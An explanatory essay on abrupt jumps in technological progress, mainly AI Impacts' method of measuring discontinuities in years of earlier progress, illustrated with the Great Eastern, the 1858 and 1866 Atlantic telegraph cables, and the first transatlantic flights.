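# Abrupt jumps in the history of technology: telegraph speed, fast flight, superconducting temperature and nuclear energy density

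## How a jump is measured in years of earlier progress

Technologies mostly improve in small steps, as when shipyards build a slightly faster ship or chemists mix a slightly stronger explosive. Occasionally one step is far bigger than the ones before it. The first telegraph cable under the Atlantic greatly increased the speed of short messages in 1858, and nuclear weapons greatly increased the energy in a kilogram of explosive in 1945. Other well-documented cases include long-range aircraft and missiles, and the ceramic superconductors of the 1980s (superconductors conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough). Forecasting a technology by extending its past trend assumes that no such step is coming, so it matters how common these steps are and what causes them.

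The largest collection of cases comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of artificial intelligence. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started it in 2014, and it was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They wanted to know whether AI would reach human-level ability gradually or in a leap. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, revised until 2021) argues that an AI that arrived in a leap would be more likely to come sooner than predicted, to shift power and to be dangerous, and that the history of other technologies could supply a starting estimate of how likely a leap is.

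Grace (2015) began with a post on nuclear weapons. AI Impacts knew of only one other good example, superconductors, when it offered the public $50 to $500 for each new one. The offer drew some press, including Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. AI Impacts eventually gathered around ninety suggestions from readers, from questions on Facebook and Quora, and from image searches for abrupt-looking graphs.

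### The calculation

The method starts with a measure, a quantity that tracks progress, such as the speed of Atlantic crossings in knots or the height of the tallest building. Most technologies can be measured in several ways. For the cotton gin, a machine that pulls the seeds out of cotton, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton and the number of injured workers, among others. A new machine can greatly change one of these measures and barely affect another. With some ingenuity, anyone can also construct a measure that jumps, so the researchers excluded measures remote from anything people care about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and near-copies of measures they already knew contained a jump.

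For each measure, the researchers gathered the records, or attempts that beat every earlier attempt, and decided what trend those records had followed up to a given date. A *discontinuity* is a single advance far above the level the trend would have reached by that date. Its size in years is the time the same advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the time that actually passed.

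size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past rate − years elapsed

In the project's example, a measure last stood at 600 units and had been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the development came 95 years early, and the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts counts a jump of 10 to 100 years as a moderate discontinuity and one of at least 100 years as a large one, and does not report jumps of less than ten years. The 95-year example is therefore moderate, but only just. AI Impacts also labels a jump of either size *robust* if a researcher judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. This label is meant to exclude unsurprising jumps, since some trends are so short or irregular that a new point could easily land a century away from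 the best-guess line.

Many technologies improve by a steady percentage each year instead of a steady amount. On such an exponential trend equal ratios take equal times, so the calculation uses logarithms:

growth rate = ln(last value ÷ first value) ÷ years between them

size in years = ln(new value ÷ last value) ÷ growth rate − years elapsed

Suppose the measure at 600 had been growing by a third of one per cent a year, which is the same 2 units at that level. The natural logarithm of 800 ÷ 600 is about 0.288. Dividing this by 0.00333 gives 86 years, so the discontinuity is 81 years instead of 95.

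The difference can be much greater than that. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, a separate investigation by Nuño Sempere, measures progress in the fastest journeys around the world in two ways. Measured in days saved, the 1931 record by aircraft was 11 years ahead of the trend. Measured in logarithms, so that every halving of the time counts equally, the same flight was 40.5 years ahead. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was 1 year ahead by the first measure and 27.5 by the second, so under AI Impacts' ten-year rule it is a moderate discontinuity only by the second. The logarithmic measure is better here, because a straight-line trend in days would soon have predicted journeys that took negative time.

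### Choosing the earlier trend

Every value in the formula except the past rate can be looked up in records. Estimating the past rate takes judgement, and AI Impacts describes a set of habits for doing so more than a fixed procedure.

The researchers treat a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and they do not generally search for a curve that fits better. A series that does not bend upward counts as linear. In ambiguous cases they lean toward exponential. For a rising measure this is the cautious choice, since an exponential curve through the same first and last records always gives a smaller jump than a straight line does. (For a falling measure, such as travel time, the order is reversed, which is why Sempere's logarithmic figures are the larger ones.)

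The researchers also have to decide when a trend began. If a measure was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, they may compare a 1992 record only with the trend since 1967. They generally recognise a new, faster trend only at its third point, because it takes two surprising records in a row to change their expectations. The second of two big steps is therefore also compared with the old, slow rate. Egypt's pyramids are an example. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the tallest structures took seven thousand years to go from 5 metres to 13, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres around 2650 BC. The Meidum pyramid, about 92 metres tall, followed some forty years later and also represented more than a thousand years of progress at the old rate. Grace counted only Djoser as robust, because after one such leap it was unclear what the trend was.

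The number of jumps in land speed records also depends on whether the earlier trend is drawn as one long straight line or several shorter ones, and either can be defended. AI Impacts found four discontinuities, of 12 to 25 years, using several lines, but there are none of more than ten years using a single line.

The rate of earlier progress is the average rate between the first and last records in the chosen period, rather than the slope of a line fitted to all the records. This makes little difference if the records lie close to a line, and the researchers choose the period with that in mind. But an error in either the first or the last record directly affects the estimated rate, and therefore the size of the jump in years. If the true rate was half the estimate, the same advance represents twice as many years of progress.

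The last rule is that a delay before a jump counts against its size. If the measure rising by 2 units a year stands still for a century and then gains 200 units in an afternoon, the gain is worth 100 years of earlier progress, but 100 years have passed, so the size of the discontinuity is zero. Although the change is sudden, the advance arrived on its expected date, and the size of a discontinuity measures only how early an advance came.

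### The *Great Eastern* on three curves

The steamship *Great Eastern* shows how much the size of a jump, measured in years of earlier progress, can depend on the choice of curve. When it was launched in 1858, it was about six times larger by volume than any other ship.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long data series for the largest ships of all kinds, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the largest battleships of Britain's Royal Navy. The world's largest ship was always at least as large as the Royal Navy's largest, and in 1855 it was the liner *Persia*, which was only about 4 per cent larger. The overall trend therefore cannot have been much steeper than the naval one. Since only a steeper trend would make the jump smaller, the comparison is unlikely to overstate the jump by much.

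The measure is an old British formula that estimates a ship's cargo capacity, in tons, from its length and width. The naval record was 1,522 tons in 1637 and 3,853 tons in 1855. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons. The three curves in the table all pass through these two naval records.

| Curve | How the naval record grows on it | Size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | by 10.7 tons a year | about 1,790 years |
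| Exponential | by 0.43 per cent a year | 416 years |
| Hyperbola | ever faster, without limit by about 1869 | 11 years |

The first figure is arithmetic on the two records, and AI Impacts reported the other two figures. Using displacement (the weight of water a ship pushes aside) instead of cargo capacity, AI Impacts got 407 years on the exponential and 13 years on the hyperbola.

A hyperbola of this kind steepens so fast that it reaches infinity at a definite date. The researchers noticed that one divided by the cube of the tonnage fell along a roughly straight line, which would hit zero, meaning a ship of unlimited size, in about 1869. In 1858 that date was 11 years off, so no ship could have been more than 11 years early, and a ship ten times the size would have scored about the same. Measured against the usual linear and exponential trends, the naval series itself has eleven discontinuities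 of more than ten years in tonnage, the largest being the 77-year jump of the iron-hulled *Warrior* in 1860. All eleven disappear when the series is measured against the hyperbola.

The hyperbola fitted two centuries of naval records well, and someone extrapolating in 1857 could reasonably have picked it. The forecast would have been badly wrong by 1869, when the curve reaches unlimited ship size. On many measures, as Grace notes, some forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. Exponential growth is common in the history of technology, while nobody has explained why ship size should follow a hyperbola. These points favour the 400-year figure, but it still depends on the choice of curve, so it is less certain than the "six times larger" figure.

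Sempere sized the same jump without a curve, by counting the years until a longer passenger ship was built. The *Great Eastern* was 211 metres long, and the first passenger ship to exceed that was the *Oceanic* of 1899, so the jump was worth 41 years. A weakness of this method is that it depends on what other people chose to build afterwards. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years and never filled its holds. For some of those 41 years, shipowners may have been able to match its length but seen no reason to.

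Sempere measures the ship by length, but using volume would give the same number of years if the trend is exponential and ships keep their proportions. The jump sounds much less impressive in length, where the ship was not quite twice as long as its predecessors, than in volume, where it was six times as large. But volume goes with the cube of length, so switching to volume triples both the logarithm of the jump and the growth rate, and the number of years stays the same. On a straight-line trend, the two measures would give different numbers of years.

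### Years and ratios

Because the gain is divided by the past rate of progress, a small gain in a slow field can equal many years of progress. In an invented example, a measure doubles every thousand years, and a new device improves it by 10 per cent a year after the previous record. Ten per cent is a little over an eighth of a doubling, so after subtracting the year that passed, the device is about 137 years ahead of its trend and counts as a large discontinuity. If another measure doubles every two years and a new device makes it sixteen times better, also a year after the previous record, the gain is four doublings, or eight years of progress. Subtracting the year that passed leaves the device seven years ahead, which is too little to count as a discontinuity.

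Lincoln Cathedral set a height record of 160 metres in 1311, and nothing beat it until the Washington Monument reached 169 metres in 1884. Over the eleven thousand years before Lincoln, the record had risen by little more than a centimetre a year on average. At that rate, another nine metres would have taken 679 years. The monument came 573 years after the cathedral, so it was 106 years early. The Empire State Building added 62 metres to the record in 1931 but was only 19 years early, because it is measured against the much faster trend that began in the 1880s.

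The sharpest reversal, in which a much larger jump counts as fewer years of progress, is in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020), which tracks the greatest height to which any man-made means had raised an object. A balloon rose to 7,280 metres in 1803, 1.8 times the previous record of 4,000. The average rate until then, calculated from a rough guess about ancient kites, was just under 2 metres a year, so the balloon's jump equalled 1,693 years of earlier progress. In October 1957 a rocket carried explosive charges that shot small metal pellets out of the Earth's gravity and into orbit around the Sun. AI Impacts estimates that within a day the pellets were more than 600 times farther away than any object sent up before. Rocket altitudes had been doubling about every four years, so this jump equalled only 35 years.

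The balloon's jump was almost fifty times the size of the pellets' jump when measured in years of earlier progress, but the pellets' jump was several hundred times larger when measured as a ratio. The researchers called the pellets' jump "robust", meaning a clear break from a well-defined trend, but not the balloon's, whose trend was mostly guesswork.

Measuring a jump in years suits the question AI Impacts set out to answer, which is how wrong someone extrapolating the old trend would have been. A ratio better measures how much new capability arrived at once, and it may be the better guide to how much an invention changed anything. Using years also makes large discontinuities very hard to find in fast-moving fields. If a measure doubles every two years, a hundred years of progress is fifty doublings, or an improvement of about a quadrillion times, and a sudden advance could transform a technology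 while falling far short of that.

### Errors and gaps in the data

Several people worked on the cases between 2015 and 2019, and their methods varied until a push for consistency in 2019. AI Impacts warns that the collection probably contains "many minor errors", judging by how many the researchers had already found and corrected. Some of the data came from sources that were not thoroughly vetted, such as the Wikipedia table behind the Royal Navy figures, which AI Impacts only spot-checked. The old tonnage formula also became less accurate for ships built after 1860. AI Impacts used displacement figures partly to test whether that formula had produced the jumps, and the results suggest that it had not.

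Missing records are a more serious problem, because a gap in the data looks the same as a jump. Two early cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts suspects that this reflects ignorance of the machines in between. Its researchers do not score a record with fewer than two earlier data points, and they sometimes exclude one if they think earlier data are missing. In other cases they estimate how much a gap could affect the result. They did not search thoroughly for balloon records between 1784 and 1803, for example. But AI Impacts points out that even if the record had risen steadily from 4,000 to 7,280 metres over those years, each year would have brought about 85 years of unexpected progress, so there must have been at least a moderate discontinuity somewhere in the gap.

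The researchers also looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the number they found supports only limited conclusions. The headline list of ten large jumps depends on the label "robust", which reflects Grace's own judgement of each graph. She expected more work to change many details. She wrote that she would not be surprised if one or two entries on the list changed, but would be if it gained or lost more than three.

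## Message delay and message capacity in the Atlantic telegraph

Until 1858, every message between Europe and North America crossed the ocean by ship, usually in about ten days. Ships had a long *delay*, the time a short message takes to arrive. But their *capacity*, the amount of text they could deliver per hour, was huge because thousands of letters arrived together. The first telegraph cable under the Atlantic had a much shorter delay but a tiny capacity, so the size of the jump depends on which of the two is measured.

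On land, messages had travelled faster than people for decades. Optical semaphores relayed signals along a chain of towers, each within sight of the next, so they could not cross an ocean. Electric telegraphs came later, and Bright (1903), in *The Story of the Atlantic Cable*, dates the first practical line, along a railway west of London, to 1837. The best American operators could sometimes handle 40 words a minute, according to PBS. Engineers laid a lasting cable across the English Channel in 1851 and another to Ireland in 1853.

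Telegraph lines on land had already begun to reduce the delay in transatlantic news. As the historian Bruce Hunt recounts in *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable* (2021), a steamer could stop at Halifax, Nova Scotia, and its news could go ahead to New York by telegraph, which saved a day or two. Frederic Gisborne, a telegraph engineer, wanted to save at least another day by extending the wires east to Newfoundland. He ran out of money, and in 1854 he took the plan to Cyrus Field, a New York businessman who had made a fortune in paper. Field checked the route on a globe and wondered why the line should stop at Newfoundland instead of going on to Ireland.

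### The cable of 1858

Field and John Watkins Brett, who had backed the Channel cable, founded the Atlantic Telegraph Company in 1856 and raised £350,000. Their cable would be nearly 2,000 miles long, more than six times the length of any earlier one, and they promised to have it working by the following summer. It broke in August 1857, and three more times in June 1858. The chairman then wanted to sell the remaining cable and close the company. Field and several other directors persuaded the board to try once more, and on 5 August 1858 two ships that had started from mid-ocean brought its ends to Ireland and Newfoundland.

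The first readable words, "Repeat, please", came through five days later. On 16 August the company sent a greeting from its British directors to its American ones. It then sent a 98-word message from Queen Victoria to President James Buchanan, which took about 16 hours to transmit.

Two short orders sent on 31 August were probably worth more than all the greetings. The British army had told two regiments in Canada to sail to help put down the rebellion in India, but no longer needed them. The full text of one order was "The Sixty-second Regiment is not to return to England." According to Bright, the two messages saved the government £50,000 to £60,000, or about a seventh of what the company had raised to build the cable.

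Accounts differ on how long the cable lasted. In *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (2018), the economist Claudia Steinwender gives three weeks; Grace gives about a month, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* gives six weeks. Bright puts the last signal on 20 October, after 732 messages. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of a working cable. In Hunt's account, only a few isolated words got through after 1 September, three weeks after the first readable message and nearly four weeks after the landing.

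The 16 hours also far overstate the time spent sending the Queen's message. Hunt points out that a crew interrupted it while lifting the cable in the Irish harbour to look for a fault. A letter from the company's secretary to *The Times*, reprinted as *The Atlantic Telegraph* (1858), supports this. The directors' 31-word greeting, sent just before the Queen's message, took 35 minutes, or about 53 words an hour, compared with about 6 for the Queen's. Cookson, in *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cable*, reports that Buchanan's 143-word reply took ten hours, or about 14 words an hour. The familiar figure of 6 words an hour therefore reflects the delay to one message and understates what the cable could send in half an hour when it was working well.

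### Why signals smeared out

Even at its best, the cable was far slower than a land line. An undersea cable is an insulated copper wire surrounded by seawater. The wire and the water store electric charge on either side of the insulation. Each pulse of current has to charge the cable before much of it reaches the far end, and the charge then takes time to drain away, so a sharp pulse arrives late and stretched out. If the operator sends the next pulse too soon, the two run together.

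Engineers called this effect retardation. In 1855 William Thomson, a Glasgow professor who later became Lord Kelvin, showed that it depends on the cable's total resistance multiplied by its total capacitance (its ability to store charge). Both grow in proportion to length. If each mile has resistance r and capacitance c, then for a cable of L miles:

retardation ∝ (r × L) × (c × L) = r × c × L²

Under Thomson's law of squares, a cable twice as long has four times the retardation. Thomson compared a 300-mile cable under the Black Sea with one across the Atlantic, in an example Hunt quotes in an earlier article, *Scientists, engineers and Wildman Whitehouse* (1996). An Atlantic cable of the same thickness would be six times as long and 36 times as slow, and it would have to be six times as thick to match the Black Sea cable's speed. Making the copper and the insulation six times as wide leaves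 the capacitance of each mile unchanged but divides its resistance by 36, which cancels the effect of the extra length.

The lag of a few seconds mattered mainly because it reduced the cable's capacity. Operators had to leave time between pulses, and a word in telegraph code takes many pulses. The delay itself would hardly matter to someone used to waiting ten days for a message. But capacity was what the company had to sell, and Europhysics News (2004) explains that if Thomson was right, a cable of this length might never carry enough traffic to pay for itself.

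Wildman Whitehouse, a surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments, told the promoters that Thomson was wrong. He reported that when he lengthened a cable from 500 miles to just over 1,000, the number of distinct signals he could send in a given time fell only from 350 to 270, whereas the law of squares predicted fewer than 90. The company made him its chief electrician.

Thomson's law describes only the cable, but an operator's speed also depends on how the current enters the cable and how sensitive the receiver is. Thomson seems to have overlooked this when he chose the Black Sea cable as his example. Hunt notes that badly adjusted instruments were probably the main reason that cable was slow. Whitehouse's figures have the same weakness, since a clumsy receiver could have reduced the count on the shorter cable too. Engineers eventually sided with Thomson, but the 1858 cable had a thin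 wire. Its chief engineer, Charles Tilston Bright, had asked for a conductor four times larger.

### High voltage and the mirror galvanometer

Whitehouse tried to overcome the weak signals by sending stronger ones. He used five-foot-long induction coils, which turn a battery's current into short, high-voltage pulses. Bright estimates about 2,000 volts. Hunt found no basis for that often-repeated number and instead cites the testimony of Cromwell Varley, an engineer from another telegraph company who had tested the coils. Varley estimated more than 10,000 volts, based on the length of their sparks.

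Varley also showed that such a voltage could make damaged insulation worse. He pricked a wire's covering with a needle, put the wire in a jar of seawater and connected it to the coils. The current burst through the pinhole and quickly burned it to nearly a tenth of an inch across.

A hole like this lets current escape into the sea, and it does most harm to signals that still have a long way to go. Hunt gives the example of a fault ten miles from the Irish end, where the path through the fault to the seabed has the same resistance as ten miles of cable. Current arriving from Newfoundland divides equally at the fault, so half of it reaches Ireland. For current sent from Ireland, the 2,000 miles of cable ahead have about 200 times the resistance of the fault, so only about a two-hundredth of the current continues to Newfoundland. In August 1858, operators in Newfoundland did have much more trouble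 reading signals than operators in Ireland did.

Bright blames the cable's failure almost entirely on the coils, though his father was its chief engineer and had a reputation at stake. Thomson wrote in 1860 that the cable would still have been working if it had been run on low battery power from the start. Hunt more cautiously argues that the coils probably made an already faulty cable worse. This fits the history better, because the company had rushed the manufacture, a storm had kinked the cable aboard ship, and instruments had shown signs of a fault while the ships were still laying it.

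Thomson instead tried to detect a weak signal rather than send a strong one. In his *mirror galvanometer*, a small current turned a tiny magnet with a mirror attached, and the mirror threw a spot of lamplight onto a screen. The light acted as a long, weightless pointer, so even a slight turn was visible. The operator could respond to the first movement of a smeared-out pulse, without waiting for enough current to work a heavier machine. The longest word the Irish station ever received entirely on Whitehouse's receiver was "be", and it read its messages with the mirror galvanometer instead. The Newfoundland station finally switched to a mirror galvanometer on 22 August and reported "signals beautiful", but the cable's insulation was already failing.

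### The cable of 1866

After another cable broke at sea in 1865, the giant ship *Great Eastern* landed a working one in Newfoundland in July 1866. This cable was about twice as heavy as the first. According to the Copper Development Association's *The Atlantic Cable*, Thomson had long recommended a thick wire, a heavy covering and very small currents. A thicker wire has less resistance and so less retardation, and small currents are less likely to burn through the insulation. Thomson had also discovered that some manufacturers' copper conducted nearly twice as well as others'. He persuaded the company to test the copper it bought from late 1857 on, which was too late for most of the first cable.

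Osborne reports in *The new Atlantic Cable transmits and receives its first messages* that the first exchange ran at 7.36 words a minute, or about 442 words an hour. Station HYPO, a blog on the history of codebreaking, calls the new cable 80 times faster than the old one, which is roughly right if the old one managed 6 words an hour. The new cable was only about eight times faster than the 53 words an hour of the directors' greeting.

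### When the ship was faster

A ship took nine or ten days to deliver a message of any length, while the time by cable grew with every word. The length at which the two take equally long is therefore:

break-even length = words per hour × hours at sea

At 9.5 days, a voyage lasts 228 hours. The table uses this figure and leaves out the time that messages spent on land.

| Cable and message | Words per hour | Time for 25 words | Ship is faster beyond |
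|---|---|---|---|
| 1858, the Queen's message | about 6 | 4 hours | 1,400 words |
| 1858, the directors' greeting | 53 | 28 minutes | 12,000 words |
| 1866, first exchange | 442 | 3.4 minutes | 100,000 words |

Grace gives the 1,400-word figure and concludes that the first cable was a big jump for short messages but not necessarily any progress for long ones. At the speed of the Queen's message, a long newspaper article would have arrived sooner by steamer. By 1866, a message had to be as long as a book for a steamer to deliver it as quickly as the cable.

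But this comparison assumes that each customer has the cable to themselves. Suppose a ship carries a modest mailbag of 1,000 letters, each 300 words long. At the rate it sent the Queen's message, the 1858 cable would have needed more than five years to send them all. The 1866 cable would have needed 28 days, so the ship still had about three times the cable's capacity.

In August 1866, Scientific American's *Cost to Message London Is "Exorbitant"* reported a published price of £20 for twenty words. At a pound a word, the cable was too expensive for the contents of that mailbag, and people used it for short, urgent news. PBS puts the traffic soon after opening at only about 50 messages a day. If they averaged 20 words, the line was carrying a tenth of what it could at its opening speed.

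### Two jumps of more than a thousand years

AI Impacts measured the average speed, in knots, of a 140-character message crossing the Atlantic. It reports that the 1858 cable was 2,085 years ahead of the earlier trend and the 1866 cable was 1,335 years ahead. Such a message is only about 25 words long, so the speed depends almost entirely on delay.

For a short message, the Atlantic telegraph brought two large jumps in speed, the second larger than the first. A fast steamer of the 1850s made 14 knots, or about 16 miles an hour. For a crossing of 2,000 miles, and with the Queen's message as the guide, the first cable carried 25 words at about 490 miles an hour and the second at about 35,000. The first jump was a factor of about 30 and the second about 70.

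As with the second of Egypt's big pyramids, AI Impacts still measured the 1866 cable against the old trend, which was mostly ships. Although the second jump was the bigger step, it probably comes out smaller in years because the average rate of past progress by then included the first cable.

How much of the progress belongs to each cable depends heavily on the interrupted message. If the directors' greeting sets the speed of the 1858 cable, that cable carried 25 words at more than 4,000 miles an hour, and most of the progress belongs to 1858. There is also a case for counting only one jump, in 1866, because messages went by ship again for nearly eight years after the first cable failed, and the 1858 record did not help merchants waiting for news in those years.

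### Field and the timing

American Heritage's *1858 One Hundred and Twenty-five Years Ago* credits the cable almost entirely to Field's perseverance. Grace is more cautious, suggesting that Field may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years. Field was the company's largest investor, argued for the last attempt in 1858 when the chairman wanted to give up, and kept raising money after the public had lost confidence.

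According to Hunt's history, however, most of the money and expertise came from Britain, and Brett and Thomson also argued for the last attempt. Field insisted on laying the cable in 1857, and Brett later admitted that the rush had caused many of the cable's problems. The failure made investors so wary that Field could not raise enough money for another try until 1864. A slower start might have produced a lasting cable before 1866, but it might also have meant that no company was formed.

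Grace notes that Field's influence on when the cable was laid hardly affects the size of the jump. Ships were improving so slowly that a cable laid ten years later would still have been more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend.

### Capacity grew smoothly

Engineers often rate a communication line by its *bandwidth–distance product*, the amount of information it carries per second multiplied by the length of the line. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) tracked this measure across all technologies from 1840 to 2015 and found no jump of more than ten years.

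A rough calculation suggests why the Atlantic cables do not stand out. A good operator sending 40 words a minute over 40 miles, the length of Samuel Morse's first line from Washington to Baltimore, transmits 96,000 word-miles an hour. The 1858 cable managed about 12,000 with the Queen's message and 106,000 with the directors' greeting, so at best it roughly equalled a short land line from the 1840s. The 1866 cable reached about 880,000, nine times the figure for Morse's line some twenty years earlier, which is growth of about 12 per cent a year.

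Here too, whether progress looks smooth depends on the choice of curve. Optical fibre, which replaced electric current with light, was a 27-year jump when measured against an ordinary exponential. AI Impacts preferred a curve whose growth rate itself rises, because it fitted better, and on that curve the jump disappears. Apart from the choice of curve, AI Impacts noted that the data cover only broad types of system and leave out better versions of the old cables and worse versions of the new ones. With those included, it thinks fibre was probably at most a twofold improvement when it arrived, worth about six years of progress.

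Since January 2023 the page has carried a notice of uncorrected errors, though AI Impacts believes they probably do not affect the overall conclusion. The data also come from a single published graph. They are better evidence that no technology abruptly increased capacity than that any particular cable was on trend. AI Impacts also found that total capacity across the Atlantic grew smoothly, but those figures start in 1956, too late to include the telegraph.

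### Cotton prices before and after the cable

A cotton price takes only a few words to send, so the cotton trade helps isolate the value of shorter delays. Merchants bought American cotton in New York, shipped it to Liverpool and had to guess what it would sell for there. Before the cable, their latest news of Liverpool prices was usually more than a week old.

Steinwender collected daily prices, shipments and freight costs from the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury* for 604 working days in the year before and the year after the cable opened on 28 July 1866. The newspapers also printed the date of their latest foreign news, so she could work out how old the merchants' information was each day.

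| Daily average | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Time for news to cross, in working days | 10.03 | 1.31 |
| Liverpool price minus New York price, in pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Cotton shipped from New York to Liverpool, in bales | 460 | 632 |

The average price gap fell by 35 per cent, and its variance, a measure of how widely it swings, fell by 93 per cent. Exports rose by 37 per cent and also became more variable, because merchants could send more when demand in Liverpool was higher. The rise in exports is uncertain, with a standard error of 72 bales on an increase of 172. Steinwender estimates the gain in efficiency at 8 per cent of the annual value of American cotton exports, with about three-quarters of it coming from the steadier price gap.

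A simple before-and-after comparison could be misleading because the American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin. The effect on prices remained after Steinwender allowed for transport costs and cotton supply and left out several weeks in 1866 when exporting was unprofitable.

Her most convincing check uses the weather, which made some steamer crossings faster than others. Even before the cable, the price gap was steadier when the news was fresher. After the cable opened, the gap became less steady whenever the line broke down. Overall, each extra day that news took to arrive made prices in the two cities diverge by a further 23 per cent. The aftermath of the war could not easily explain that pattern. The 8 per cent figure is less secure, because it depends on an economic model and covers a single commodity.

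### How much depends on choosing one ocean

AI Impacts thought a jump was likely in transatlantic message speed because the measure excludes technologies that worked only on land or over short distances. If the measure were the fastest way to send a short message anywhere, the 1858 cable would not have set a record, because land telegraphs had been faster for twenty years.

There was a reason to choose the ocean, since Liverpool merchants eagerly invested in the company to get American prices sooner. But they cared about the whole journey from New York, and the cable was only one part of it. Clerks still had to receive and resend each message at several stations, and according to Station HYPO, a gap in the line beyond Newfoundland initially kept the time from London to New York at 24 hours.

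By Steinwender's figures, news crossed about eight times faster after the cable opened. This is far less than the factor of about 2,000 between a steamer and the 1866 cable for sending a 25-word message across the sea, but it is still a large gain by the standards of shipping. Grace puts the fastest liners of 1909 at about 30 miles an hour, not quite twice the speed of the best steamers of the 1850s. At that rate, ships would have taken more than 160 years to become eight times faster. Measured from city to city, the telegraph's jump is perhaps a tenth the size of those that AI Impacts reports.

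Measuring progress on the Atlantic route also affects how sudden it looks. Telegraph engineers had spent two decades improving their wires, insulation and instruments, but this had sped up Atlantic messages only by the day or two saved by telegraphing ahead from Halifax. A cable that ended in mid-ocean would have been useless. An alternative route proposed around 1860 would have crossed in four shorter sections, by way of the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland. Its longest section was 700 miles, so by the law of squares it could have carried signals about eight times as fast as a similar 2,000-mile cable. Even on that route, a telegram could not have gone from Europe to America by cable alone until the last section was in place.

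## A range threshold in crossing the Atlantic by air and missile

An aeroplane that can fly only halfway across the Atlantic cannot set a transatlantic speed record, however fast it is. Range is a *threshold* here, a minimum that a technology must reach before its speed counts. Until aeroplanes had enough range to cross, engineers could make them faster every year without affecting the record. When one did cross, all the speed gained in the meantime entered the record at once. Grace suggests that this explains two large jumps, one by a converted bomber in 1919 and the other by a Soviet missile in 1957.

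AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* tracks the average speed of the fastest craft that carried a living person across the Atlantic, or very probably could have. Its *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* does the same for weapons. Until 1957 the fastest way to deliver a weapon was by crewed craft, so the two measures have the same records up to then.

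### From liners to Alcock and Brown

In April 1838 two steamships, the *Sirius* and the *Great Western*, raced to New York at average speeds of 8 and 9 knots. Shipping companies later competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner, and their engineers added iron hulls, screw propellers and steam turbines. In the trend AI Impacts uses, liner speeds rose from 10.98 knots in 1841 to the *Mauretania*'s 26.06 knots in 1909, a gain of about 0.22 knots a year.

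The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, the Flyer of 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, or 26 knots. Liners reached that average speed in 1909, so a Flyer with the range to cross the ocean would have been about six years ahead of them, which is too little to count as a discontinuity. The six-year figure also overstates the lead, because it compares the Flyer's top speed with a liner's average over thousands of miles. Grace thinks the Flyer was probably not ahead at all if both are measured the same way.

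The longest flight grew from 24 miles in 1905 to 146 miles in 1909 and about 1,180 miles in 1914, while the fastest aircraft went from 38 to about 135 miles an hour. None of this affected the Atlantic record, because the shortest crossing is about 1,600 miles. The *Daily Mail* offered £10,000 in 1913 for a flight across within 72 hours, but the First World War suspended the contest. When it reopened, the manufacturer Vickers replaced the bomb racks on a Vimy bomber with fuel tanks. John Alcock and Arthur Brown took off from Newfoundland on 14 June 1919 and came down in an Irish bog just under 16 hours later.

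AI Impacts puts their average speed at 106 knots, about four times the liner record. At the liners' rate of improvement, the gain of 80 knots would have taken 361 years. It took about ten, so the flight was 351 years ahead of the trend. Each knot adds four and a half years to that figure, so using another published average, 100 knots, would reduce it by 27 years.

The choice of curve matters much more. On an exponential through the same two liner records, speed grows by 1.3 per cent a year and the flight is only about 100 years ahead of the trend. The exponential also fits the years in between rather better. The fastest liner in 1875 averaged 15.4 knots, compared with 16.9 on the exponential and 18.5 on the straight line. A jump of about 100 years is easier to defend than one of 350 years, though it only just qualifies as large.

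The jump would have been smaller if the Atlantic had been narrower. In February 1914 the pilot Karl Ingold flew 1,056 miles non-stop in 16 hours and 20 minutes, an average of 56 knots. If the Atlantic had been a thousand miles wide, a flight like his could have crossed it at a speed about 130 years ahead of the linear trend for ocean liners. Aircraft first crossed the actual Atlantic five years later, when they were nearly twice as fast.

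Aircraft could land on the way, but this made the crossing much slower. An American flying boat crossed in stages a few weeks before Alcock and Brown. Its longest hop covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole crossing took more than ten days, while the *Mauretania* needed less than five. An aircraft with half the range needed for a nonstop flight was therefore slower than a ship, rather than providing half the time savings.

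It is debatable whether the Vimy meets AI Impacts' own standard, which requires that the craft could deliver a living person "with high probability". Another aircraft had come down in the sea that May with an overheating engine, and Alcock twice lost control in fog and nearly hit the water. If the record belongs instead to the first aircraft that could cross reliably, the jump comes later and is probably bigger, because aircraft kept getting faster while the liner record did not change until 1929.

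### A threshold without a jump

The explanation also requires the new technology to improve faster than the old one. Suppose aeroplanes had started at the Flyer's 26 knots in 1903 but gained only 0.22 knots a year, as liners did. In 1919 they would have crossed at between 29 and 30 knots, when the liners' trend stood at about 28. Their lead would still have been about six years, as it was in 1903, so the sixteen years they took to gain enough range would not have increased it.

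Steamships passed a range threshold when they were only slightly faster than the best sailing ships. Vaclav Smil recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *Crossing the Atlantic* (2018) that the *Sirius* carried 460 tonnes of coal, enough for nearly 5,400 kilometres. That was not quite enough to reach New York, so the crew also had to burn several drums of resin. Smil credits steam with more than halving the crossing time, which is fair for an ordinary voyage, since sailing ships usually took six weeks to go west. The best sailing ships were much quicker, especially eastward with the wind behind them. The sailing ship *Columbia* reached Europe in just under 16 days in 1830, while the steamship *Great Western* took 14 days and 16 hours on its first eastward crossing.

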